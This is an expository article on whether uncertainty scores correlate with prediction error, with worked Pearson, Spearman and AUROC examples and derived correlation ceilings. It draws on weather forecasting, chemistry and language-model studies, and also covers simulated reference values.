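# Does predictive uncertainty track prediction error? Correlation tests of uncertainty methods and their pitfalls

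## What is compared when uncertainty is checked against error

Weather services, chemists and machine-learning researchers use uncertainty quantification methods to give each prediction an uncertainty score, which should be larger where the prediction is less reliable. A common way to test these scores is to collect predictions whose outcomes are now known, measure how wrong each one was, and compute a correlation between the scores and the errors.

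The computation takes a line or two of code, but the resulting number is much harder to interpret, mostly because an uncertainty score and a prediction error are different kinds of quantity.

### Scores, errors and error distributions

Any number can serve as an uncertainty score if larger values mean less certainty. The most familiar score is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. Some neural networks directly output both a predicted value and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the possible values around it. Other methods predict the same case many times and measure how much the predictions disagree. Weather forecasters run a simulation repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, and machine-learning researchers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The collection of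 simulations or networks is called an ensemble, and the standard deviation or variance of its predictions is called the ensemble spread.

Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, used ensembles of 16 networks and also tried a score that involves no probability. For each new molecule, they took the average distance to its eight nearest neighbours in the training data, reasoning that a model is less reliable for molecules unlike its training examples. This distance has no fixed relation to the units of the error, so it can rank molecules but can't indicate how large any error will be without further adjustment.

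Entropy, another common score, measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, sort the members of a weather ensemble into bins and compute $-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of members in bin $i$. The entropy is 0 bits if eight forecasts all fall in one temperature bin, and 2 bits if they are split evenly over four. Researchers apply the same idea to the different texts a language model might generate in reply to a question.

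The error is the difference between a single prediction and its outcome, taken as an absolute or squared value. When the prediction is an answer to a question, the error is a label of right or wrong.

Suppose a forecast of tomorrow's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the errors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, about 68% of them should be smaller than 2 degrees and about 5% larger than 4. But only one error will be observed tomorrow. It could easily be 0.1 degrees, which would not show that the standard deviation was wrong. Grimit and Mass therefore define forecast uncertainty as the whole distribution of errors, from which the observed error is a single random draw. Similarly, in the *Spread skill correlation* entry of the Glossary of Meteorology, spread estimates the expected difference between forecast and outcome, not the difference in an individual case.

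In a small simulation in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) took ten increasing standard deviations and drew one random error from each. The rank correlation between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors was 0.56. When they drew 100 errors from each and averaged their sizes, the correlation rose to 1.0. The standard deviations were exactly right both times. Real test sets usually have only one observed error for each stated uncertainty, as in the first case.

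Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more data cannot remove, such as the scatter of a laboratory measurement, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction, but researchers still dispute where the line falls. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that noise in one model can become learnable structure in a richer one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes gaps in knowledge that no amount of data from the setting where the model is used would close, though one sample from elsewhere would. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes that anyone who calls uncertainty reducible should name the resource that would reduce it.

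A correlation test uses the total prediction error, which comes from both noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), so a score that captures only one will miss some of the variation in error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of score for models of atoms and molecules. For models without pretraining, the aleatoric score ranked errors better than the epistemic score on all four test sets. Pretraining on data that is easier to produce but less exact reversed that order on three of the four. The total of the two scores ranked errors best throughout, although sometimes by less than the statistical margin.

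### Three coefficients on five predictions

Suppose a method makes five predictions and states a standard deviation for each, and the outcomes then reveal these absolute errors:

| Prediction | Stated standard deviation | Absolute error | Rank of error | Difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

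The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. With $u_i$ for the scores, $e_i$ for the errors and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2 \; \sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

The average score is 3 and the average error is 2.5. The numerator is 10, and the two sums under the root are 10 and 19, so $r = 10/\sqrt{190} \approx 0.73$.

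The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so that only the order of the values counts. When no two values tie, it reduces to a shorter formula, which *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) gives for exactly this use:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$, and $N$ is the number of cases. The squared differences in the table add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.70$. The sign matters because a score with a correlation of −1 would be lowest where the errors are largest, even though *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) correctly describes both 1 and −1 as perfect monotonic relationships.

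AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies where each prediction is simply right or wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wrong–right pairs in which the wrong one has the higher score}}{\text{all wrong–right pairs}}$$

A tie counts as half a pair. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking and 1.0 to perfect separation. For the two correlations, by contrast, 0 means no relation. Using AUROC on numerical errors requires choosing a threshold first, as *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) does for simulations of atoms. If errors above 2.5 count as wrong, then B and E are wrong and A, C and D are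 right. E has a higher score than all three right predictions, but B has a higher score than only A, so the AUROC is 4 pairs out of 6, or 0.67.

The choice of threshold has a large effect in a set this small. With the same predictions and scores, lowering the threshold to 1.5 makes D count as wrong too and raises the AUROC to 5/6, while raising it to 5 leaves only E wrong and gives an AUROC of 1.0.

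A single large error also affects the three coefficients very differently. If B's error had been 30 instead of 3, the Pearson correlation would have fallen from 0.73 to −0.21 and the Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.40. The AUROC at the original threshold would have stayed at 0.67, because B already counted as wrong. Sensitivity to large errors may be useful to someone who cares about rare large failures, but not to someone who wants a stable comparison of methods.

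### Accuracy, ranking, calibration and narrowness

All three coefficients mainly reflect how well the scores rank the errors. A method can have at least three other desirable properties. Accuracy is how small the errors are. Calibration is whether the stated uncertainties match the errors in size. Narrowness, which Dai and colleagues and many statisticians call sharpness, is how small the stated uncertainties are, regardless of the errors. The next table alters the five-prediction example in four ways to show that these properties can vary separately. Its last two columns give the root mean square (the square root of the average square) of the errors and of the stated standard deviations, which should roughly agree for a calibrated method.

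| Version | Mean absolute error | Spearman | Typical error | Typical stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 0.70 | 3.17 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviations in reverse order | 2.5 | −0.70 | 3.17 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviations ten times larger | 2.5 | 0.70 | 3.17 | 33.2 |
| Every standard deviation equal to 3.17 | 2.5 | undefined | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Errors and standard deviations halved | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

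Reversing the order of the standard deviations ruins the ranking but doesn't change accuracy, narrowness or overall calibration. Calibration within groups of similar uncertainty would become very poor, however, because the smallest stated uncertainty would belong to the largest error. Making the standard deviations ten times larger preserves the ranking but makes the stated uncertainties far too wide. A method that assigns 3.17 to every prediction matches the typical error exactly but doesn't help distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Halving both the errors and the standard deviations makes the method twice as accurate and its stated distributions half as wide, but leaves every correlation coefficient unchanged.

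A high correlation therefore does not show that the other three properties hold. This does not matter when the user needs only a ranking, as when a laboratory has the budget to recheck a hundred results and wants to pick the most doubtful ones. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to read the score as a margin of error.

### Who runs the test, and why

Weather forecasters have run this comparison since the 1980s. Hoffman and Kalnay (1983), in *Lagged average forecasting, an alternative to Monte Carlo forecasting*, found a strong correlation between ensemble spread and loss of predictability in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Forecasters want to know whether today's three-day forecast deserves less trust than usual, and from 1990 the US National Meteorological Center issued predictions of how skilful its forecasts would be. Wobus and Kalnay (1993), in *Two Years of Operational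 Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC*, report that the most important predictor by far was how well the centre's own forecast agreed with recent forecasts, chiefly those of the British, Japanese and European centres. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* later tested ensemble spread, the size of recent errors and the local gradient of the forecast field over North America for each day of 2004, and found that spread was the best overall predictor of absolute error. However, the correlation coefficients in the weather studies that Grimit and Mass reviewed are generally below 0.6 to 0.7, and Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, had already argued that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation.

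Chemists use models to screen many molecules and then test a few candidates in the laboratory. They want low uncertainty to mean low error, so that the final candidates are good ones. At other times they measure the molecules with the highest uncertainty, because those measurements should improve the model most. In 2020 Hirschfeld and colleagues found no method that ranked errors reliably across five datasets. One of the better methods reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 on a property computed by formula, which has no measurement noise, but only about 0.1 on noisy measurements of a similar property. On the measured data, the quarter of predictions with the lowest stated uncertainty had larger errors than the test set as a whole. More recent correlations are steadier but still not close to 1. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* reports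 values from about 0.26 to 0.64.

In computer vision and robotics, the prediction is often a whole image, with an uncertainty for every pixel. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) tests several measures on stereo disparity, the shift between two camera views used to estimate distance, and argues that an autonomous system needs an estimate of how wrong a prediction is likely to be. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) computes Pearson and Spearman correlations on medical scans after slightly blurring both the uncertainty map and the error map. Blurring averages the errors of neighbouring pixels, which partly compensates for having only one observed error per pixel, but the correlation then describes small regions rather than single pixels.

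Researchers who work on language models mostly want to catch answers that the model has made up. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, call the comparison of uncertainty with error a "risk correlation experiment" and name AUROC as its most common measure. The error is a right/wrong label. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), for example, a second model supplies the label by checking whether the answer and a reference answer imply each other. Pearson and Spearman correlations are still used where the target is continuous, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists them alongside AUROC in its survey of evaluation measures.

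There is little agreement on what counts as a good correlation between uncertainty and error. Rasmussen and colleagues collected some judgments from the chemistry literature. One group considered its score a useful proxy for error based on Spearman correlations between 0.2 and 0.65. Another obtained 0.52 and warned against assuming that ranking predictions by uncertainty is a good approximation to ranking them by error. Both could be right, because the correlation coefficient alone is not enough to judge how good a result is.

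To interpret a correlation between uncertainty and error, a reader first needs to know what correlation a perfectly correct uncertainty score would have reached on the same cases. The reader also needs to know whether the result would change with squared instead of absolute errors, or if the rank correlation were replaced by a curve that tracks the remaining error as the most uncertain cases are removed. Other questions are how many cases it takes to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3, whether a significance test helps, and whether faulty right/wrong labels or a mixture of easy and hard cases could have produced the correlation by themselves. Even if the correlation is real and as high as it could be, it remains to be checked whether the stated uncertainties are the right size and whether they lead to good decisions, both when someone acts on a threshold and when a search through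 thousands of candidates favours the ones whose errors are larger than the score indicates.

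## Why a perfect uncertainty score correlates only moderately with error

An uncertainty score can reach a Spearman correlation of 1 with error only if it ranks every individual error correctly, and even an exactly correct standard deviation doesn't contain the information needed to do that. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* gives the usual description of the correlation, in which 1 is perfect agreement and higher values are better. That description doesn't settle whether the chemists satisfied with values from 0.2 to 0.65 were right, or those wary of 0.52.

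Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, treats each error as a random draw whose scale is the stated uncertainty. In symbols,

$$E_i = \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $E_i$ is the error with its sign, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation for that case, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect method supplies the right $\sigma_i$ every time, but no method can supply $\varepsilon_i$, which is pure chance. The ceiling, meaning the correlation that a perfectly correct score would reach on a given test set, therefore depends on how much $\sigma$ varies compared with the chance factor.

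### Two predictions at a time

Take two predictions with correct standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and independent Gaussian errors $s_1\varepsilon_1$ and $s_2\varepsilon_2$. The first error is larger in size when $s_1|\varepsilon_1| > s_2|\varepsilon_2|$.

Now plot $|\varepsilon_1|$ along the horizontal axis and $|\varepsilon_2|$ along the vertical axis. Because both factors have the same Gaussian distribution, every direction from the origin is equally likely, from 0 degrees (along the horizontal axis) to 90 degrees. The first error is larger whenever the direction lies below the angle whose tangent is $s_1/s_2$. The probability is that angle's share of the quarter-circle:

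$$P(|E_1|>|E_2|) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

| Ratio of the two standard deviations | Chance that the more uncertain prediction has the larger error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 56% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 94% |

So a prediction with twice the uncertainty of another will still be the more accurate of the two about three times in ten. The five predictions with stated standard deviations of 1 to 5 make ten pairs. If those standard deviations are exactly right, the formula gives an average of 7.1 pairs in the correct order. The errors in the example put eight in the correct order, so its Spearman correlation of 0.70 is slightly higher than a perfect uncertainty score would give on average.

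In most real test sets the uncertainties are closer together than that. For chemical data, Rasmussen and colleagues consider it reasonable for the highest uncertainties to be roughly three times the lowest. Even in the most widely separated pair, the prediction with the higher uncertainty would then have only an 80% chance of having the larger error, and for most pairs the chance would be much closer to 50%. In their simulations with correct Gaussian uncertainties and one error drawn from each, the Spearman correlation was 0.55 over a wide range of standard deviations but only 0.31 when the standard deviations ran from 0.5 to 1.5.

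### A ceiling that depends on how much uncertainty varies

The Pearson correlation between $\sigma$ and the absolute error has an exact ceiling. To derive it, let $m$ be the average of $\sigma$ over the test set, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of $\sigma$ divided by $m$. When $c = 0.5$, the stated uncertainties typically differ from their average by half of that average. Let $a$ be the average of $|\varepsilon|$, which for a Gaussian is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$.

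The absolute error is $\sigma|\varepsilon|$, and the chance factor is independent of $\sigma$. The covariance between $\sigma$ and the absolute error is therefore $a$ times the variance of $\sigma$, or $a c^2 m^2$. The average squared error equals the average of $\sigma^2$, which is $m^2(1+c^2)$, and the average absolute error is $am$. Subtracting the square of the second from the first gives the variance of the absolute error, $m^2(c^2+1-a^2)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations leaves

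$$r_{\max} = \frac{a\,c}{\sqrt{c^2 + 1 - a^2}}$$

The average $m$ cancels, so only the relative variation matters.

| $c$ | Ceiling for Gaussian errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.29 ($\sigma$ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5) | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.58 ($\sigma$ spread evenly from 0 upwards) | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| no limit | 0.80 |

If every prediction is equally uncertain, the uncertainty score cannot rank them. The more the uncertainties vary, the higher the correlation can be, but for Gaussian errors it never exceeds 0.80. This limit depends on the error distribution, which determines $a$. It is 0.87 for uniform errors, which are equally likely anywhere between two bounds, and below 0.80 if large errors are more common than in a Gaussian.

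The correlations are modest because chance often changes the error more than real differences in uncertainty do. The size of the error is the product $\sigma|\varepsilon|$, and its logarithm is $\ln\sigma + \ln|\varepsilon|$. For a Gaussian, the second term has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so chance alone typically multiplies or divides the error by about three.

Measurement noise lowers the ceiling further. Suppose the model's uncertainty runs evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and each laboratory measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correct total standard deviation then runs from about 2.1 to 2.5, and the ceiling drops from 0.34 to about 0.08. This may explain part of the drop that Hirschfeld and colleagues saw between computed and measured properties, but it doesn't explain why their least uncertain predictions had larger errors than average.

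### What meteorologists found about spread and skill

Meteorologists worked out much of this in the 1990s, while trying to understand why ensemble spread predicted forecast error only moderately well. One early study, *Predicting regional forecast skill using single and ensemble forecast techniques*, compared several predictors over five months of daily 36-hour forecasts. The spread among forecasts from different weather centres had a correlation of 0.40 with the model's error. A regression on the initial analysis and the forecast reached 0.58, and an optimal combination of three predictors reached 0.71.

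Many ensembles were bad, but the correlation between spread and error can be moderate even with a perfect model, where the simulated atmosphere and the forecasts obey the same equations. Barker studied this case in 1991, and Grimit and Mass list that work among the studies that found widely scattered errors and moderate correlations. Houtekamer explained the result statistically in 1993. According to Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues in *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, he used a simple random model to show that the correlation between spread and absolute error will not be large even under ideal conditions.

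In Houtekamer's model, the spread follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm is Gaussian. The standard deviation of that logarithm, $\beta$, measures how much the spread changes from day to day. It relates to $c$ by $c = \sqrt{e^{\beta^2}-1}$, and as it grows, the correlation rises towards the same limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Grimit and Mass report typical values of $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.5 for real ensembles. With these values, the formula gives a ceiling on the correlation between 0.36 and 0.53.

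Some published correlations are higher than this, up to the 0.6 to 0.7 that Grimit and Mass give as the usual maximum. They need not contradict it, because the studies measured spread and error in different ways. An error averaged over a region is less affected by chance than an error at a single place. With $\beta = 0.3$, averaging the absolute errors of ten independent places that share the same spread would raise the ceiling from 0.36 to 0.78. Some studies also kept only the days with extreme spread, and this selection increases $c$.

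Whitaker and Loughe tested the explanation on operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. If the variation in spread limits its correlation with error, spread should predict error better where it varies more from day to day, and they found a geographical pattern consistent with this. They also expected spread to be most informative when it is far above or below its usual value for the location, although establishing what counts as extreme requires a long record.

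The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* uses a short operational record of two winters. To study the causes, the researchers ran a simplified model of the atmosphere on 21 years of observed winds. The spread of three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic. The map highlights values of $\beta$ above 0.28. At that threshold, the correlation ceiling is just 0.34, so even in the better regions a perfect forecast of uncertainty would correlate fairly weakly with single errors.

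#### Small ensembles

So far we have assumed that every $\sigma$ is known exactly. An ensemble estimates $\sigma$ from a limited number of members, which weakens the correlation further. With $\beta = 0.3$ and perfect Gaussian ensembles, the ceiling of 0.36 falls to about 0.34 for 50 members, 0.32 for 20 and 0.27 for eight, the size of the two University of Washington ensembles that Grimit and Mass describe. Pernot warns that with fewer than ten members, the estimated uncertainty is so uncertain that judging calibration may be unrealistic.

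Kolczynski and colleagues measured a related effect by simulating 100,000 forecasts, grouping them by ensemble variance, and fitting a line to the variance of the errors in each group. For a perfect ensemble, the line should have a slope of 1. The slope was about 0.71 with 20 members and came close to 1 only with more than 200, though the grouped variances were still very tightly related. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) finds the same flattening in longer-range forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over about 85% of the area, the slope for real errors did not differ significantly from what the limited ensemble size alone would produce.

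### Dividing by what a perfect ensemble would reach

If the ceiling differs between test sets, a natural remedy is to express the observed correlation relative to it. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, do this with a normalised score:

$$SS = \frac{r_{\text{forecast}} - r_{\text{ref}}}{r_{\text{perfect}} - r_{\text{ref}}} \times 100\%$$

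To get $r_{\text{perfect}}$, they pick one ensemble member at random, treat it as the weather that occurred, and correlate the spread with the resulting errors. This guarantees that the outcome comes from the same distribution as the forecasts. The baseline $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the correlation for a simpler alternative, and it is 0 if that alternative assigns the same error distribution to every day.

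They applied this to ECMWF rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin at four lead times. The observed correlations were 0.33, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.36, and the corresponding perfect values were 0.68, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.49. With a baseline of 0, the forecast with a correlation of 0.33 achieved 49% of what was possible and the other three achieved 73% or 74%, a clear difference that is hard to see in the observed correlations alone.

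A baseline of 0 is easy to beat, however. Hopson and colleagues also tried a statistical model in which the expected error depends only on the amount of rain in the forecast, and it did better than the ensemble's spread on the correlation measure. A forecaster could therefore get at least that much information about uncertainty without running an ensemble.

Hopson argues in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) that the most serious fault of the raw correlation is that it mixes the reliability of the ensemble with the stability of the physical system. When weather is about equally predictable every day, even an excellent ensemble gets a low correlation. The paper therefore separates whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble from whether its variations correspond to changes in the expected error. The normalised correlation measures only the second.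 In tests on temperatures in the western United States and the flow of the Brahmaputra, statistical correction of the forecasts raised the spread-error relationship to that of a perfect ensemble, but removed some of the information in the varying spread. A method can therefore approach 100% on the normalised score even if its spread gives little indication of which days are risky.

Other meteorologists would rather drop the correlation altogether. Jewson (2004) argues in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* that it does not measure how much information the spread contains. Grimit, in *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, objects that it assumes a straight-line relationship and that users care about every small change in error. Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, keeps the comparison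 but takes the logarithm of both spread and error before fitting a line. The random part of the error then has the same scatter at every level of spread, so the fit can be tested properly. The correlation stays moderate because the logarithm doesn't remove that random part.

### Simulating the reference

The formula for the ceiling applies to Pearson correlations and needs $c$. For Spearman correlations it is easier to simulate. Rasmussen and colleagues proposed the following procedure for chemical data, and Pernot had proposed the same idea for error-removal curves. The result is the simulated reference:

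1. Take the list of standard deviations that the method stated for the test set.
2. For each one, draw an artificial error from a Gaussian distribution with that standard deviation.
3. Compute the correlation between the stated standard deviations and the sizes of the artificial errors.
4. Repeat the drawing many times, typically 1,000, and average the correlations.
5. Compare the correlation for the real errors with this average.

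The stated uncertainties in the artificial data are correct by construction, so the average over repetitions shows what the method should have achieved if its uncertainties were right. The scatter between repetitions shows how much the result could vary by chance alone. The real errors are used only in the last step.

The procedure requires a choice of error distribution, which the standard deviation alone does not determine. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, argues that this makes the reference unreliable for correlations. For each of nine test sets from the literature on materials and molecules, Pernot computed the Spearman correlation and two references, one using Gaussian errors and the other using a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. The t distribution has the same standard deviation but produces more very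 small and very large errors.

| Test set | Observed correlation (95% interval) | Gaussian reference | Student's t reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion, random forest | 0.50 (0.47 to 0.54) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2. Perovskites, random forest | 0.62 (0.60 to 0.64) | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 3. Diffusion, linear model | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.30) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 4. Perovskites, linear model | 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
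| 5. Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 6. Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 7. QM9 molecules | 0.31 (0.30 to 0.33) | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 8. Solubility measure logP, smaller training set | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.00) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 9. logP, larger training set | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.26) | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the test cases many times and recomputing the correlation each time. Only sets 3 and 4 are compatible with their references, whichever error distribution is used. Pernot attributes the agreement to luck and does not accept it as a validation.

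Pernot recommends simulating a reference value from the error distribution that the method prescribes. If the method prescribes none, the analyst simulates at least two references from different distributions, such as the Gaussian and the Student's t distribution above. If the references differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the analyst should not use the statistic for validation. If they agree, the analyst checks whether the reference lies inside the bootstrapped interval of the observed value. The correlation fails this workflow because its two references differ too much. When the error distribution is unknown, Pernot concludes that analysts can do no better than check that the correlation is positive, and recommends error-removal curves based on squared errors instead.

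This seems too strict as a practical rule. The references in the table differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, but they fail the comparison because each one averages 10,000 simulations, which reduces its statistical uncertainty to about 0.0002 or less. With enough simulations, almost any difference will fail. A difference of 0.02 does matter for set 7, where nearly 14,000 molecules make the observed value very precise. The difference matters little for set 8, where the observed correlation is −0.03 and the references are 0.10 and 0.11.

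Still, the objection is stronger than those small gaps suggest. When Pernot fitted Student's t distributions to the real errors divided by their stated uncertainties, six of the nine sets had heavier tails than the alternative used in the table. Set 6 had the heaviest, so its true reference is probably below 0.48 and its shortfall smaller than it looks. The choice of coefficient matters too. With $c = 0.5$, moving from Gaussian errors to the same Student's t distribution lowers the Pearson ceiling from 0.51 to 0.45, a much larger change than for any rank correlation in the table. An analyst who uses ranks and tries error distributions resembling the real one can reasonably use a simulated reference to detect large discrepancies, but small ones mean little.

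### How a score can exceed its reference

Sets 1, 2 and 9 have correlations clearly above their references. This can happen because the references are simulated from the stated uncertainties, and if those are wrong, the reference may not be the true ceiling.

Suppose the true standard deviations are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and a method ranks them perfectly but compresses them to between 0.9 and 1.1. Its Pearson correlation with the real errors is still 0.34, the true ceiling, because rescaling doesn't affect it. But the reference is only 0.08, because the artificial errors are drawn from standard deviations that hardly vary. If the method had stretched them to between 0 and 2, the reference would have been 0.55, and the same perfect ordering would appear to fall well short of it.

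So an observed correlation above or below the reference suggests that the stated uncertainties don't match the errors, but it doesn't show whether their order or their size is wrong. In set 9, the range of uncertainties was too narrow. When Rasmussen and colleagues stretched it with a more flexible formula, the observed correlation stayed at 0.23 while the reference rose to 0.24. A wrong assumption about the error distribution can also create a gap. The observed correlation may exceed a Gaussian reference if real errors are less scattered around their expected size than Gaussian ones, for example because they contain a bias that grows with the stated uncertainty.

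### Comparing correlations between test sets

Sets 4 and 6 have the same observed correlation, 0.40. This is about what correct uncertainties would produce in set 4, but well below what they would produce in set 6. Set 3, at 0.26, fits its reference better than set 7, at 0.31. Ranking these methods by the raw coefficient would therefore give the wrong order, so Pernot sees little sense in comparing correlations from different datasets.

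Likewise, we can't check either group of chemists' verdict without knowing the distribution of uncertainties. A correlation of 0.52 is close to perfect if the standard deviation of the true uncertainties is half their mean. If it is twice their mean, the ceiling for a Pearson correlation is 0.76, and 0.52 is disappointing. If the uncertainties are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, 0.52 is suspiciously high.

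Raw coefficients are comparable when two scores are tested against the same errors, such as an aleatoric and an epistemic score for one model on one test set. Both scores then have the same ceiling, and the one with the higher correlation orders the errors better, apart from sampling error. Raw coefficients from models with different predictions are not directly comparable, even on the same test cases, because the models' errors differ and so do their ceilings.

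This is the usual situation with language models. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), models predict molecular properties and state a standard deviation for each prediction. The study correlates the standard deviations with the absolute errors over sets of 150 molecules. A model that is about equally unreliable on every molecule will get a low correlation however well it judges its own uncertainty. The stated values also repeat often, with a median of only 30 distinct values per 150 molecules, so many pairs of molecules are tied. A simulated reference built from these values would account for the ties, but it would also reproduce any mistake in the range of the values.

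## Squared error or absolute error

The ceiling formula derived above applies to comparisons of standard deviations with absolute errors. Many studies compare variances with squared errors instead, and papers often use one pairing or the other without comment.

For a rank correlation the choice makes no difference. Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order, so the Spearman correlation between $\sigma$ and $|E|$ is identical to the one between $\sigma^2$ and $E^2$. AUROC doesn't change either, as long as the analyst squares the threshold too. The Pearson correlation does change, because it depends on the distances between values. Here are the five predictions again, with squares:

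| Prediction | Standard deviation | Absolute error | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 25 | 36 |

Squaring the errors leaves the Spearman correlation at 0.70 but raises the Pearson correlation from 0.73 to $456.5/\sqrt{374 \times 889.05} \approx 0.79$, mostly because of prediction E, which has both the largest uncertainty and the largest error. E accounts for 70% of the numerator before squaring and 80% after. Squaring can also lower the Pearson correlation. If B's error were 30 instead of 3, the correlation would be −0.21 with absolute errors and −0.38 with squared errors.

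An analyst could also mix the two kinds by correlating standard deviations with squared errors (0.71 here) or variances with absolute errors (0.78). Hopson and colleagues list measures that pair naturally. They match the absolute error with the ensemble's standard deviation, or with the average absolute difference between the members and their mean, and they match the squared error with the ensemble variance. Matching helps because a Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. If the uncertainties are correct, the expected absolute error is proportional to $\sigma$ and the expected squared error equals $\sigma^2$, so the matched pairs lie around a straight line and the mixed pairs around a curve. On average, no other function of $\sigma$ can correlate more strongly with the squared error than $\sigma^2$. The loss from mixing is usually small. With Gaussian errors and log-normal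 standard deviations that vary by half their mean, mixing lowers the ceiling by about 0.03. With only five predictions, chance can easily hide a loss that small, as it does for the 0.78.

### The ceiling for squared errors

The squared-error ceiling follows from the same model, $E_i = \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance factor with a standard deviation of 1. Let $M$ be the average of $\sigma^2$ over the test set, and let $c_2$ be the standard deviation of $\sigma^2$ divided by $M$. Let $k$ be the kurtosis, the average of $\varepsilon^4$, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when very large errors are more common.

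Because $\varepsilon^2$ averages 1 and is independent of $\sigma$, the covariance between $\sigma^2$ and the squared error is simply the variance of $\sigma^2$, or $c_2^2M^2$. The average of $E^4$ is $k$ times the average of $\sigma^4$, which gives $kM^2(1+c_2^2)$. Subtracting $M^2$, the square of the average squared error, leaves a variance of $M^2(kc_2^2+k-1)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

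$$r_{\max} = \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{k\,c_2^2 + k - 1}}$$

As $c_2$ grows, this rises towards $1/\sqrt{k}$. For Gaussian errors the limit is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, compared with 0.80 for absolute errors. Hopson and colleagues also give the 0.58 limit.

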